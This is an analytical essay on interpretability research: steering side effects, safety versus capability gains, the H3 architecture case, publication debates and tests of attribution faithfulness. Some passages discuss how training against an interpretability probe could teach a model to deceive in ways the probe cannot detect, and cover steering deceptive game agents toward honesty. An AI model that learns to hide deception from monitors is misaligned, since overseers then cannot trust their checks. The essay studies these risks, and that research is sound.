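The same problem affects the paper's result on a version of the game Among Us, in which two "impostors" win by deceiving the other players. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors towards honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the fixed target and to 80% with reflection. They attribute this to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. But the fixed target lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the impostors' extra losses may have come from worse play. Researchers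 could measure how many by steering the impostors with a meaningless vector that lowers MMLU by the same amount.

The settings had to keep the steered text at 90% or more of its normal rating for fluency and structure. The fixed target met that requirement despite damaging the model's general ability. It preserved general ability on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, so general ability has to be checked separately for each model.

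Other before-and-after comparisons have found similar losses. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) used a commercial tool to steer models with SAE features towards 14 styles of behaviour, such as being empathetic or authoritative. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average behaviour score rose from 3.09 to 3.57, while accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions fell from 85.5% to 73.4%. With a plain prompt instead, accuracy was 86.9%, but the behaviour score hardly changed. Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting errors, since the researchers marked any response without a proper answer tag as wrong.

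Testing a method at a single steering strength can make it look better than it is, because side effects usually grow with strength. Yang, Jiang and colleagues varied the strength in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) and plotted how clearly the target concept appeared against an average of eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge, maths and resistance to jailbreaks. On both models they tested, no activation steering method made the concept appear more clearly than a written prompt did without also causing more side effects.

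### How to read the two changes together

| Target property | General ability | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Unchanged | The best case for a safety gain, since capability can't explain it |
| Rises | Falls | Not a capability gain, but possibly a result of damage |
| Rises | Rises | Unclear, because the extra ability may have raised the safety score |
| Unchanged | Rises | A capability gain only |
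| Unchanged | Falls | A cost with no benefit |
| Falls | Rises | More capability at the expense of safety |
| Falls | Unchanged | A loss of safety that a test of general ability would miss |
| Falls | Falls | General damage |

Showing that a model's capabilities are unchanged requires a large enough test. If a model gets 80% of questions right, its score on a 200-question test has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a three-point loss.

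Safety and capability can rise together. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. When they reversed the steering vector, the improvements disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that the improvements came from the vector's direction rather than from slightly disturbing the model.

Besides changing general ability, steering towards one behaviour can change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these side effects using 67 behaviours on three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effects. Researchers therefore can't assume, for example, that an honesty vector won't affect refusals just because the two directions look unrelated.

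### When a gain is both

Some critics would say that the distinction between safety gains and capability gains is mistaken, because a model that makes fewer errors is both more useful and less likely to give someone the wrong dose of a drug. Ren and colleagues accept that safety and capability are intertwined, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* denies claiming that they are always independent.

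They compare rates of progress, looking for *differential safety progress*, meaning improvements that raise safety more than they raise everything else. This avoids having to classify each improvement as either safety or capability. In the invented table, suppose an intervention raises model C's capability score from 0.0 to 0.8 and its truthful answers from 33% to 50%. Model D already has that capability score and gives 50% truthful answers, so the extra capability could account for the whole gain in truthfulness. If truthful answers had risen to 65%, 15 points would remain after allowing for the extra capability. A real study shouldn't rely on a single neighbouring model for this estimate. A better comparison would be another copy of C, improved by ordinary training until it reaches the same general ability.

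Ren and colleagues also use relative progress to set priorities. They argue that if a safety property reliably improves with scale, safety researchers should leave it to the people who are scaling models anyway and work on something else. This is reasonable only if the benchmark measures the property well. The post acknowledges that a high correlation might mean that a benchmark misses the cases where safety doesn't improve with capability. It also expresses hope of finding training techniques that make the two improve together, and a technique that succeeded would produce a high correlation too.

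## Judging whether the performance test moves the field towards capability work

A paper that reports general ability alongside a safety score lets readers judge one method, but some researchers worry about the direction of interpretability as a whole. If performance gains lead to paper acceptances, funding and customers, the field might slowly come to supply techniques for building stronger models, even if nobody in it wants that.

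The argument has three steps: reviewers, funders and customers reward performance gains; researchers then choose problems where gains are easy to show; and developers use the results to build more capable models. Each step is plausible, but the evidence for them is patchy.

### What reviewers, funders and customers reward

There is little evidence that reviewers favour papers that report performance gains. According to the position paper on actionability, papers are accepted for novelty, while reviewers dismiss working applications as engineering. Authors certainly advertise gains, though, sometimes more prominently than the explanation.

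For example, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained an SAE on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. For each picture, they amplified whichever features were active. On one collection of small photographs, accuracy rose from 63.96% to 68.08%. They also worked out what this does to the activations **x**, before a final rescaling:

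steered activations = **x** + α(**x** − **b**) + α**ε**

Here α is the strength, **b** is roughly the average activation and **ε** is the SAE's reconstruction error. Apart from the error term, the method pushes each image's activations away from the average, which doesn't require an SAE. Repeating the experiment with the plain average would show how much the SAE contributes. The gain is useful for classifying images, but it is weak evidence about whether the features represent concepts. The paper is some evidence of what its authors expected readers to value, but it doesn't show that reviewers would have rejected it without the gain.

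Investors have put a good deal of money into interpretability, but their reasons are less clear. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. It announced the funding together with a new programme for shaping what models learn during training, which fits the first link. Later in 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI held the talks while its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, which suggests its leaders wanted oversight at least as much as higher benchmark scores.

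It is also unclear what customers will pay for. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a Google DeepMind researcher, one reader could see no source of profit large enough to justify Goodfire's valuation except helping the leading companies train their models. The post's author thought this would be a poor business plan. There are only about five such companies, and each could redo the work itself, so the author doubted that any would pay more than about $25 million. Companies that adapt open models seemed to the author more promising as customers. These are informed guesses, and sales figures would be better evidence.

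### What researchers choose to work on

In the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a rough picture of where interpretability researchers look for gains. They want to turn interpretability from an "observational science" into a way of improving language models. They describe a pipeline in which researchers find the components responsible for a behaviour and change them to improve the model. They group the applications under three aims: alignment, capability and efficiency.

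Their appendix lists the papers under each aim. It also marks those that only analyse or monitor a model, without changing it. Counting the rows gives these approximate totals:

| Aim | Area | Papers | Papers that change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Safety and reliability | 35 | 35 |
| Alignment | Fairness and bias | 15 | 13 |
| Alignment | Persona and role | 19 | 16 |
| Capability | Languages | 21 | 19 |
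| Capability | Knowledge | 41 | 35 |
| Capability | Logic and reasoning | 37 | 26 |
| Efficiency | Training | 27 | 11 |
| Efficiency | Running the model | 38 | 26 |

That makes 69 papers for alignment, 99 for capability and 65 for efficiency. Alignment accounts for about 30% of the total, or 35% excluding the papers that only analyse.

Zhang and colleagues set out to survey ways of improving models, so papers that only try to explain a model were less likely to be included. The sample therefore can't show what share of *all* interpretability research aims at capability. A few papers may also appear twice.

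The categories are debatable too. Zhang and colleagues put the paper that introduced SHIFT in the knowledge category, although its main application was to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Their efficient training category includes well-known attempts to explain how models learn, although that work wasn't meant to make training more efficient. The persona category counts as alignment, but a company might give a chatbot a different personality just to attract users.

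Many of the efficiency papers also count as interpretability only in a loose sense. About three quarters of those on running models efficiently find important components by "magnitude analysis", the survey's term for ranking parts of a model by measures such as the size of their activations. An engineer can use such a ranking to decide which layers to store with fewer digits without knowing what the layers do. Counting these papers as interpretability makes the field look more focused on efficiency than it probably is.

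Above all, a count at one date can't show whether the field is moving towards capability work. Even if the share of capability papers had risen, the reason might be that language models became commercially important, which would have led researchers to work on capability regardless of what reviewers asked for.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues shows how a performance test can become part of a field's standards. It proposes a minimal benchmark for applied interpretability. For mathematical reasoning, the benchmark mainly measures accuracy and the share of words that signal reflection, and it tests general ability to check for side effects. The survey suggests that the change in reflection words after researchers remove a feature could measure how faithfully the feature was identified. Steering experiments give reason to doubt this, since a feature can change how often a model writes "wait"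 without representing any reasoning. If this benchmark became standard, researchers would have a reason to look for features that affect maths scores. But it also covers safety, where it scores models higher for refusing harmful requests and lower for refusing harmless ones, so it wouldn't push researchers only towards capability.

Goodfire, a company that considers the second link an advantage, states it most clearly. In its *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, its researcher Thomas McGrath writes that machine learning succeeds by finding a metric that correlates with what people care about and optimising for it. He finds most proposed interpretability benchmarks uncompelling and proposes asking instead whether researchers can use their tools to make training produce the results they want. This is a direct statement of the performance test. Whether it moves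 the field towards capability work depends on which results people want, which could be honesty as easily as better mathematics.

### The case of H3

The best-known case of interpretability contributing to capability work is H3, a design for language models that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, introduced. Most language models are Transformers, which use attention to compare every token with earlier ones. For a text of N tokens, the cost of attention grows with N². A *state space model* (SSM) instead keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token:

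*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Here *u* is the input, *x* the summary and *y* the output. The amount of computation grows only as N log N, but earlier SSMs were clearly worse than Transformers at predicting text.

To find out what SSMs lacked, Fu and colleagues used research on *induction heads*. These are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what came after it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had argued that such heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

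Fu and colleagues built two small tests of this ability. In the induction head task, a special marker appears in a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the model must recall the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees several pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", and must answer "2" when "a" appears again. The older SSMs did badly, which suggested that they couldn't remember what followed a particular event or compare distant tokens.

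H3 supplies both abilities:

output = **Q** ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V**)

**Q**, **K** and **V** are three versions of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The inner SSM shifts its memory by one place at each step, so [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. This lets the layer detect that the current token comes right after "a". The first multiplication then passes the current token to the outer SSM, which stores it. The last multiplication outputs the stored token when "a" appears again.

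The table compares the designs. The recall tests used two-layer models. The last two columns give perplexity for models of about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older SSM) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
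| Gated State Spaces (older SSM) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Without any attention, H3 narrowed the gap between SSMs and Transformers from 3.4 points to 0.4. This is good evidence that the tests had identified a real weakness.

But the result people noticed was that a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 point. The table suggests that interpretability had little to do with that, because the Gated State Spaces hybrid also beat the Transformer, by 0.8, even though Gated State Spaces alone almost completely failed the induction head task. Two attention layers apparently supply the missing abilities whichever SSM they are combined with. The H3 hybrid is also the version that Fu and colleagues scaled up. At 2.7 billion parameters, its perplexity on a large text collection was 5.4, against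 5.7 for a Transformer of the same size. At 1.3 billion parameters, it generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer.

H3's design also drew on work outside interpretability. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, and they loosely modelled the layer on an existing substitute for attention that needs less compute. Someone might have reached H3 without the research on induction heads, though perhaps later.

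People still disagree about whether any of this mattered for the most capable models. In the discussions of 2023, some AI safety researchers treated H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been theoretical. They also pointed to Hyena, a design that built on H3 and whose paper credited interpretability researchers for inspiration. Sceptics replied that most advances had come from scale and from trial and error. One of them asked for a single advance in the state of the art that had depended decisively on looking inside models. The answer was Hyena, which was then a promising paper but not part of any leading model.

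Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, went on to develop Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023, and theoretical work such as *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites the two designs together. Gu and Dao also tested Mamba on an induction head task, continuing the use of the tests that Fu and colleagues had borrowed for H3. Companies have since released large models that combine Mamba layers with attention, such as AI21's Jamba. This doesn't show that the research on induction heads made frontier models better, and outsiders can't easily check because the companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their designs.

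H3 is evidence that interpretability can help capability research, but it is weaker evidence that the *performance test* causes it to do so. Olsson and colleagues were trying to explain how Transformers learn from a prompt, not to raise a score. Fu and colleagues could use the explanation because it was general and apparently true. Researchers who cared only about understanding would have written the same paper on induction heads, and people designing model architectures could still have borrowed from it.

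### Whether to publish interpretability research

This possibility was central to a 2023 debate about whether interpretability researchers should publish their work. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought there was no general answer. They proposed that researchers weigh how easily each result would help alignment against how easily it would help capabilities. Researchers would at first share results that could greatly advance capabilities only with a small trusted group, and publish the rest widely.

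Hobbhahn and Chan accepted that the study of particular networks had led to very few capability gains, but they weren't very reassured. They expected better interpretability tools to help with both alignment and capabilities. If so, the lack of gains might only mean that interpretability wasn't yet good enough to help with anything. They also expected a few publications to have most of the impact, so the fact that several minor papers did no harm would be little evidence of what a major one would do.

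Hobbhahn also made a more optimistic argument, using the idea of a *defender's advantage* from biosecurity. Research on better masks and ventilation has this advantage because it protects people without teaching anyone how to make a more dangerous virus, while research that makes viruses more capable mostly helps attackers. He argued that many kinds of interpretability also have a defender's advantage because they help people align models more than they help people make them more capable. He made exceptions, especially for findings that let engineers improve a system without understanding why it got better.

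The comparison with masks is imperfect because a mask doesn't improve a virus, while a tool for finding faults in a neural network is useful to anyone who has one. One critic argued that capability researchers will usually be the first to find a use for a general insight, because there are more of them and their problems are easier. The critic recommended narrower research, such as on how models represent values, which is less likely to be useful for anything else.

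A reply pointed out a gap in this argument. The number of people on each side doesn't determine how much that side gains from the new insight, and the gain is what matters. If developers already have many ways to strengthen their models, another may add little, but one more workable method could be enormously valuable to safety researchers if they have almost none.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who supports interpretability, was more cautious in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to make a strategic difference, it would seriously improve capabilities before it produced safety, so researchers would need to stop publishing before then. He hoped that researchers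 across organisations would form a network, share findings freely within it and promise not to use them to advance the capabilities frontier.

One commenter thought Soares underestimated the harm secrecy does because he treated interpretability as a series of insights. If it is more like a software library, it improves because thousands of people use it, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if anyone could then easily look inside a model. Whether that is a good trade depends on what people would find and on whether the six-month estimate is accurate.

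The incentive argument also came up when Hobbhahn and Chan asked other researchers for their opinions. One replied that publication rules matter less than the choice of research. This researcher judged work by how accurate it was and how much it taught people about models, and would be sad to see a field in which people gained status by improving models. Another pointed out that many techniques that make models easier to interpret also make them perform worse. Researchers who judge methods by performance gains might neglect such techniques, which would be a loss even if no interpretability finding were ever used in a frontier model.

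### Interpretability as part of training

In 2023, people mostly worried that capability researchers would borrow findings from interpretability papers. By 2026, some interpretability researchers were trying to shape models directly. Goodfire describes its mission as building "safe and powerful AI" by understanding models instead of relying on scale alone. McGrath calls the training part of this programme *intentional design*.

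His main example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at maths and also make it talk like a pirate. To see the two effects separately, Goodfire computes a score for each SAE feature:

score of feature *i* = average over tokens of *a*ᵢ × (**f**ᵢ · **g**)

Here *a*ᵢ is how active the feature is, **f**ᵢ is its direction and **g** is the gradient at that token. A large score, positive or negative, means that the training step strongly affects that feature. A researcher, or a language model with a list of principles, could then keep the maths and leave out the pirate talk. McGrath writes that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same habit another way, but that other algorithms avoid this problem.

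McGrath denies that Goodfire is trying to create superintelligence through AI that improves itself. He wants to develop alignment techniques faster because others seem to be racing towards superintelligence. Goodfire's early applications fit this aim reasonably well. One reduced a model's hallucinations, which are confident false statements. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that didn't sacrifice broader capability gains. Both applications make a model safer in some respects, and also more attractive to customers. More precise control over training would also help a company that wanted only stronger models.

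The main objection is that training against an interpretability technique can make the technique unreliable, which has little to do with capabilities. Suppose a probe detects deception in a model's activations, and developers penalise the model whenever the probe detects it. The model might stop deceiving people, or it might learn to deceive them in a way the probe can't detect. Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". *goodfire and training on interpretability* gives the general rule as "optimization pressure on interpretability technique [T] eventually degrades [T]". Its author recognises that selecting parts of the gradient is structurally different from penalising a detected thought, but doesn't know whether the difference is enough to avoid the problem.

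If developers use interpretability in training, they may lose it as an independent check on their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has discussed using interpretability as a test set, which means keeping it out of training and using it to examine the finished model. McGrath accepts that training on interpretability conflicts with this plan. He suggests using tools that need few resources, such as SAEs, in training and keeping more resource-intensive ones for the final examination, though he admits this is still hypothetical. He also notes that the tools may all fail together if they rely on the same assumptions about how models represent things.

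Goodfire has some evidence that a detector can still work after being used in training. In its work on hallucinations, a probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model and supplied a reward for the model in training. McGrath reports that this kept working through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The result is encouraging, but a model has no obvious reason to conceal an honest mistake from its developers, so a model that was deliberately deceiving them would be a harder test.

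*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research into training on model internals without endorsing the technique for frontier models. Developers already train on a model's behaviour, which is also only a proxy for what they want, and the author, a DeepMind researcher, sees no fundamental reason why training on internals must be worse. Repeatedly retraining a probe while training the model against it seems riskier than using a fixed probe, because it pressures the model to become unreadable by any such probe. If the probe was fixed, the developer can probably train a new one afterwards.

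The author also suspects that using internals purely for capability, for example to make a model write tidier code, would do less damage to later audits than using them to make a model honest. If so, this complicates the usual worry about capability work, because a safety target could spoil the detector that auditors need, which a capability target might leave intact.

Critics in the comments worried more about what companies would do with the research than about the research itself. One predicted that companies would adopt any method that seemed to solve a commercial problem unless somebody had already shown that it taught models to hide things. The author thought that the difficulty of changing a company's training system would delay adoption, but another commenter estimated that the changes would take at most a few days. None of these views is a laboratory's official policy. The author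 adds that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in the reports it publishes with new models, and regards those uses as experimental. The independent check that critics want to protect is therefore still being developed.

### What the field might reward instead

If the field dropped performance tests, researchers might instead compete to tell the most attractive story about what happens inside a model. This problem is better documented than the drift towards capability work. Reviews by Nauta and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues both found many papers that relied on a few examples that looked right.

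Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in the recent essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread early evidence as showing that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The most famous example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. He argues that researchers can study neurons directly instead of first untangling them with an SAE.

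*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that some researchers were delighted by the essay, and one called it a major moment in scientific history, but Christopher Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings.

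Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and it may well be right. It also reports results that other people can check, such as that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version of the old network with ordinary design improvements. But "easy to interpret" is a judgement that a person, or another model, makes by looking at examples. A downstream task would add a test of whether neurons are the right units. If they are, people who choose which neurons to remove from a biased classifier should do at least as well as people who choose SAE features.

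The essay also counts against the first link in the incentive argument. During talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The essay's central claim is about understanding, and a very large potential buyer took an interest without needing to see a benchmark gain.

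### Data that could show a drift

Whether the performance test *causes* a drift depends on what researchers would have done under a different test, so counting papers can't answer the question alone. The first link would be the easiest to test. Experimenters could randomly assign each reviewer one of three versions of the same paper, identical except that one includes an accuracy gain, one includes a safety result of similar size, and one includes neither. If reviewers preferred either result to none but had no preference between safety and accuracy, the performance test would encourage applications without favouring capability.

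For the second link, researchers could look for a conference or funder that began to require a downstream demonstration, and compare it with similar ones that didn't. Suppose the share of capability papers rose from 40% to 55% at the conference with the new rule, and from 40% to 50% elsewhere. The rule could then explain at most about 5 of the 15 points, because the other 10 would probably have come anyway. Such a comparison needs a lot of papers. With *n* papers from each conference in each period, and shares near one half, the standard error of the estimate is about

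√(4 × 0.25 / *n*) = √(1/*n*)

With 100 papers in each group, the uncertainty is 10 percentage points, far too large to detect a 5-point effect. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 1,600 papers in each group. A single workshop has too few papers, so researchers would have to pool papers from many venues. People who don't know which venue a paper came from should sort the papers, and they would need a category for work that helps both safety and capability.

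To test the third link, researchers could take two sets of interpretability papers from the same years, one supported by performance gains and the other by tests of faithfulness or prediction, and find the later papers on training and architecture that cite them. They would then ask those papers' authors whether the finding had changed a design decision, since a paper can cite a finding without using it. If papers with performance gains led to more such changes than the others, and few of the changes concerned safety, that would support the incentive argument. If exploratory papers led to just as many, as H3 suggests they might, changing the test would do little to keep interpretability out of capability work.

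## Testing a method against known answers and new predictions

Researchers can test whether an explanation matches a model without measuring whether it improves performance. They can damage the model and check that the explanation changes, delete whatever the explanation marks as important, train a model whose decision process they already know, or use the explanation to predict behaviour nobody has observed yet. These tests assess faithfulness more directly than a performance gain does, but each can mislead in its own way.

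### Randomising the model

The simplest test, which doesn't require known answers, is to destroy what a model has learned and check whether the explanation changes. It should change if it describes what the model had learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the attributions for an image's pixels. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

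Maps made from plain gradients changed when the network was randomized, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, stayed almost the same even after all 17 blocks of an ImageNet network had been randomized. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

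Some methods, such as integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost immediately when they included plus and minus signs. This happens because such methods multiply the gradient by the input. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 3, −1, 2 and −1, the scores are 0, 0, 2 and −1. If a random network's gradients are −2, 4, −1 and 2, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and 2. Both maps highlight the same two pixels, because the other two are black, but a different pixel supports the answer in each map.

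Passing this test proves little, because a "method" that printed the network's weights in an arbitrary order would also pass. Failing is more informative, but whether a method fails depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object, such as an espresso, in a network trained on the task, but highlighted other objects as well in a random network. In photographs with a single object in the middle, there may be little else for a map to highlight.

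Heatmaps have also helped researchers find real faults. The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection used for an image-recognition contest. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that heatmaps for a horse classifier highlighted a copyright mark in the corner of the picture. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers erased the mark, and it labelled a photograph of a sports car "horse" when they pasted the mark onto it. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the mark, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), and the contest's organisers and participants had missed it for years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

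Those heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. For some networks this method amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input, so it belongs to the family whose heatmaps stay partly the same after randomisation. The researchers used the heatmap only to form a suspicion, which they confirmed by editing the photographs, so the discovery doesn't show that the family is reliable. An unreliable heatmap can still be worth looking at if somebody checks what it suggests, but a heatmap that shows nothing wrong is no reason to think the model is sound.

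### Removing what matters and retraining

Removal tests, which delete the highest-scoring parts of an input, are more direct. But accuracy might fall whichever parts are deleted, because the network never saw inputs with missing parts in training.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how serious this is. Their network classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained from scratch on photographs altered this way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there, and the original network couldn't use it.

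They therefore proposed a test called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Compute the attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A good attribution should produce a larger fall.

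They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. As they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the worst ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

On ImageNet, most methods did worse than chance. The table also includes a variant in which the researchers *kept* only the highest-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy is better.

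| How pixels were ranked | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

The last two methods compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues concluded that these two were far better than the rest and that the three popular methods above them were no better than random guesses.

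The right-hand column makes this conclusion less certain. VarGrad, the best method at finding pixels to remove, is the worst at finding pixels to keep. Guided backpropagation is the best at finding pixels to keep, although it fails the randomisation test. Hooker and colleagues gave this second test less weight because it separated the methods less clearly. But both tests measure what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which depends on the photographs as well as on the original network. Guided backpropagation preserves edges, which would help almost any network recognise objects.

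Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a method can improve its score while losing all information about the model. For example, suppose the right answer always equals the first of two pixels, but a badly trained model relies on the second. A faithful attribution identifies the second pixel, but it looks worthless because the model still scores 100% when retrained on the first pixel alone. A rule that always picks the first pixel, without using the model, looks perfect because removing that pixel reduces the retrained model's accuracy to chance.

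They found the same problem in practice. On photographs of birds, removing 90% of the pixels at random left the retrained network with 62.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 5.3%. Neither choice uses the model, but the network can still infer much of what was removed when the remaining pixels are scattered across the image. Blurring an attribution map makes its highest-ranked pixels clump together, and blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although it can't add information about the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so some of those two methods' lead may come from the shape of what they remove.

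*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the shape of the removed regions can also help the retrained network. For example, a very accurate map of a horse would leave a horse-shaped hole, which the network could use to identify the horse.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces the poor results partly to negative attribution scores. Suppose a network must choose between "cat" and "tiger", and whiskers add 1 to its internal score for "cat" and 3 to its internal score for "tiger". If the two scores were equal before, the whiskers lower the probability of "cat" from 50% to 12%. An attribution for "cat" will correctly give the whiskers a negative score. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attribution scores first, so the whiskers stay in the image, and a retrained network can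 use them to recognise cats.

Their alternative retrains only the network's last layer, which takes about a hundredth of the compute and keeps most of the original model. They measure accuracy when keeping the pixels with the highest scores, and again when removing those with the largest absolute scores. They report the area between the two curves, which is zero if the ranking makes no difference.

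| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Both networks classify ImageNet photographs, but SwinT is a transformer and ResNet50 is an older design. Integrated gradients did well on one and almost failed on the other, so a good score supports a method only for the kind of model it was tested on. The argument for the new test is also somewhat circular. Cai and colleagues defend it partly on the grounds that, on small datasets, it ranked integrated gradients first, as theory had led them to expect, but the test is needed only if theory can't tell us which method is best.

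### Planting a cue

Removal tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew what the model relied on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) altered the data so that they would know this.

Adding a watermark to every picture of one bird species doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on the watermark, because it might still recognise the bird. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. A model could do well from the animal alone, so a correct attribution would not necessarily highlight the background.

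They therefore first assigned the species labels at random, so that nothing about the bird could predict the label. Then they altered only the pictures with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of the picture or changing its brightness. A model that ignores the alteration can expect only 50% accuracy. On a test of 200 pictures, the chance that such a model scores 95% is far below one in a trillion. Any model that does so must be using the alteration, and the attribution should fall on the altered region R:

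share = (sum of |score| over pixels in R) / (sum of |score| over all pixels)

This should be close to 1. R has to include the place where a watermark would be, because a model can also rely on its absence.

The researchers trained 100 models, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP, the best of five attribution methods, put an average of 69% of its scores in the altered region. Random scores would have put 40% there, because the region covered 40% of the picture, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect result. It did worse with faint watermarks, which people most need help with, than with conspicuous ones.

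When only some of the labels are randomized, the correct share of credit for the cue is a range. Suppose 80% of the pictures keep their original label. A model can then reach almost 100% accuracy using the cue alone, at most 80% using the bird alone, and 50% by guessing. The Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing credit, averages the accuracy the cue adds over guessing (50 points) and over using the bird alone (at least 20). The cue should therefore get at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but its scores followed this pattern only for watermarks.

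Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model predicted the labels with more than 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using these words. Many people had treated a model's attention, the weights with which it combines words, as a guide to which words are important to it. Yet the changed words made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the attention.

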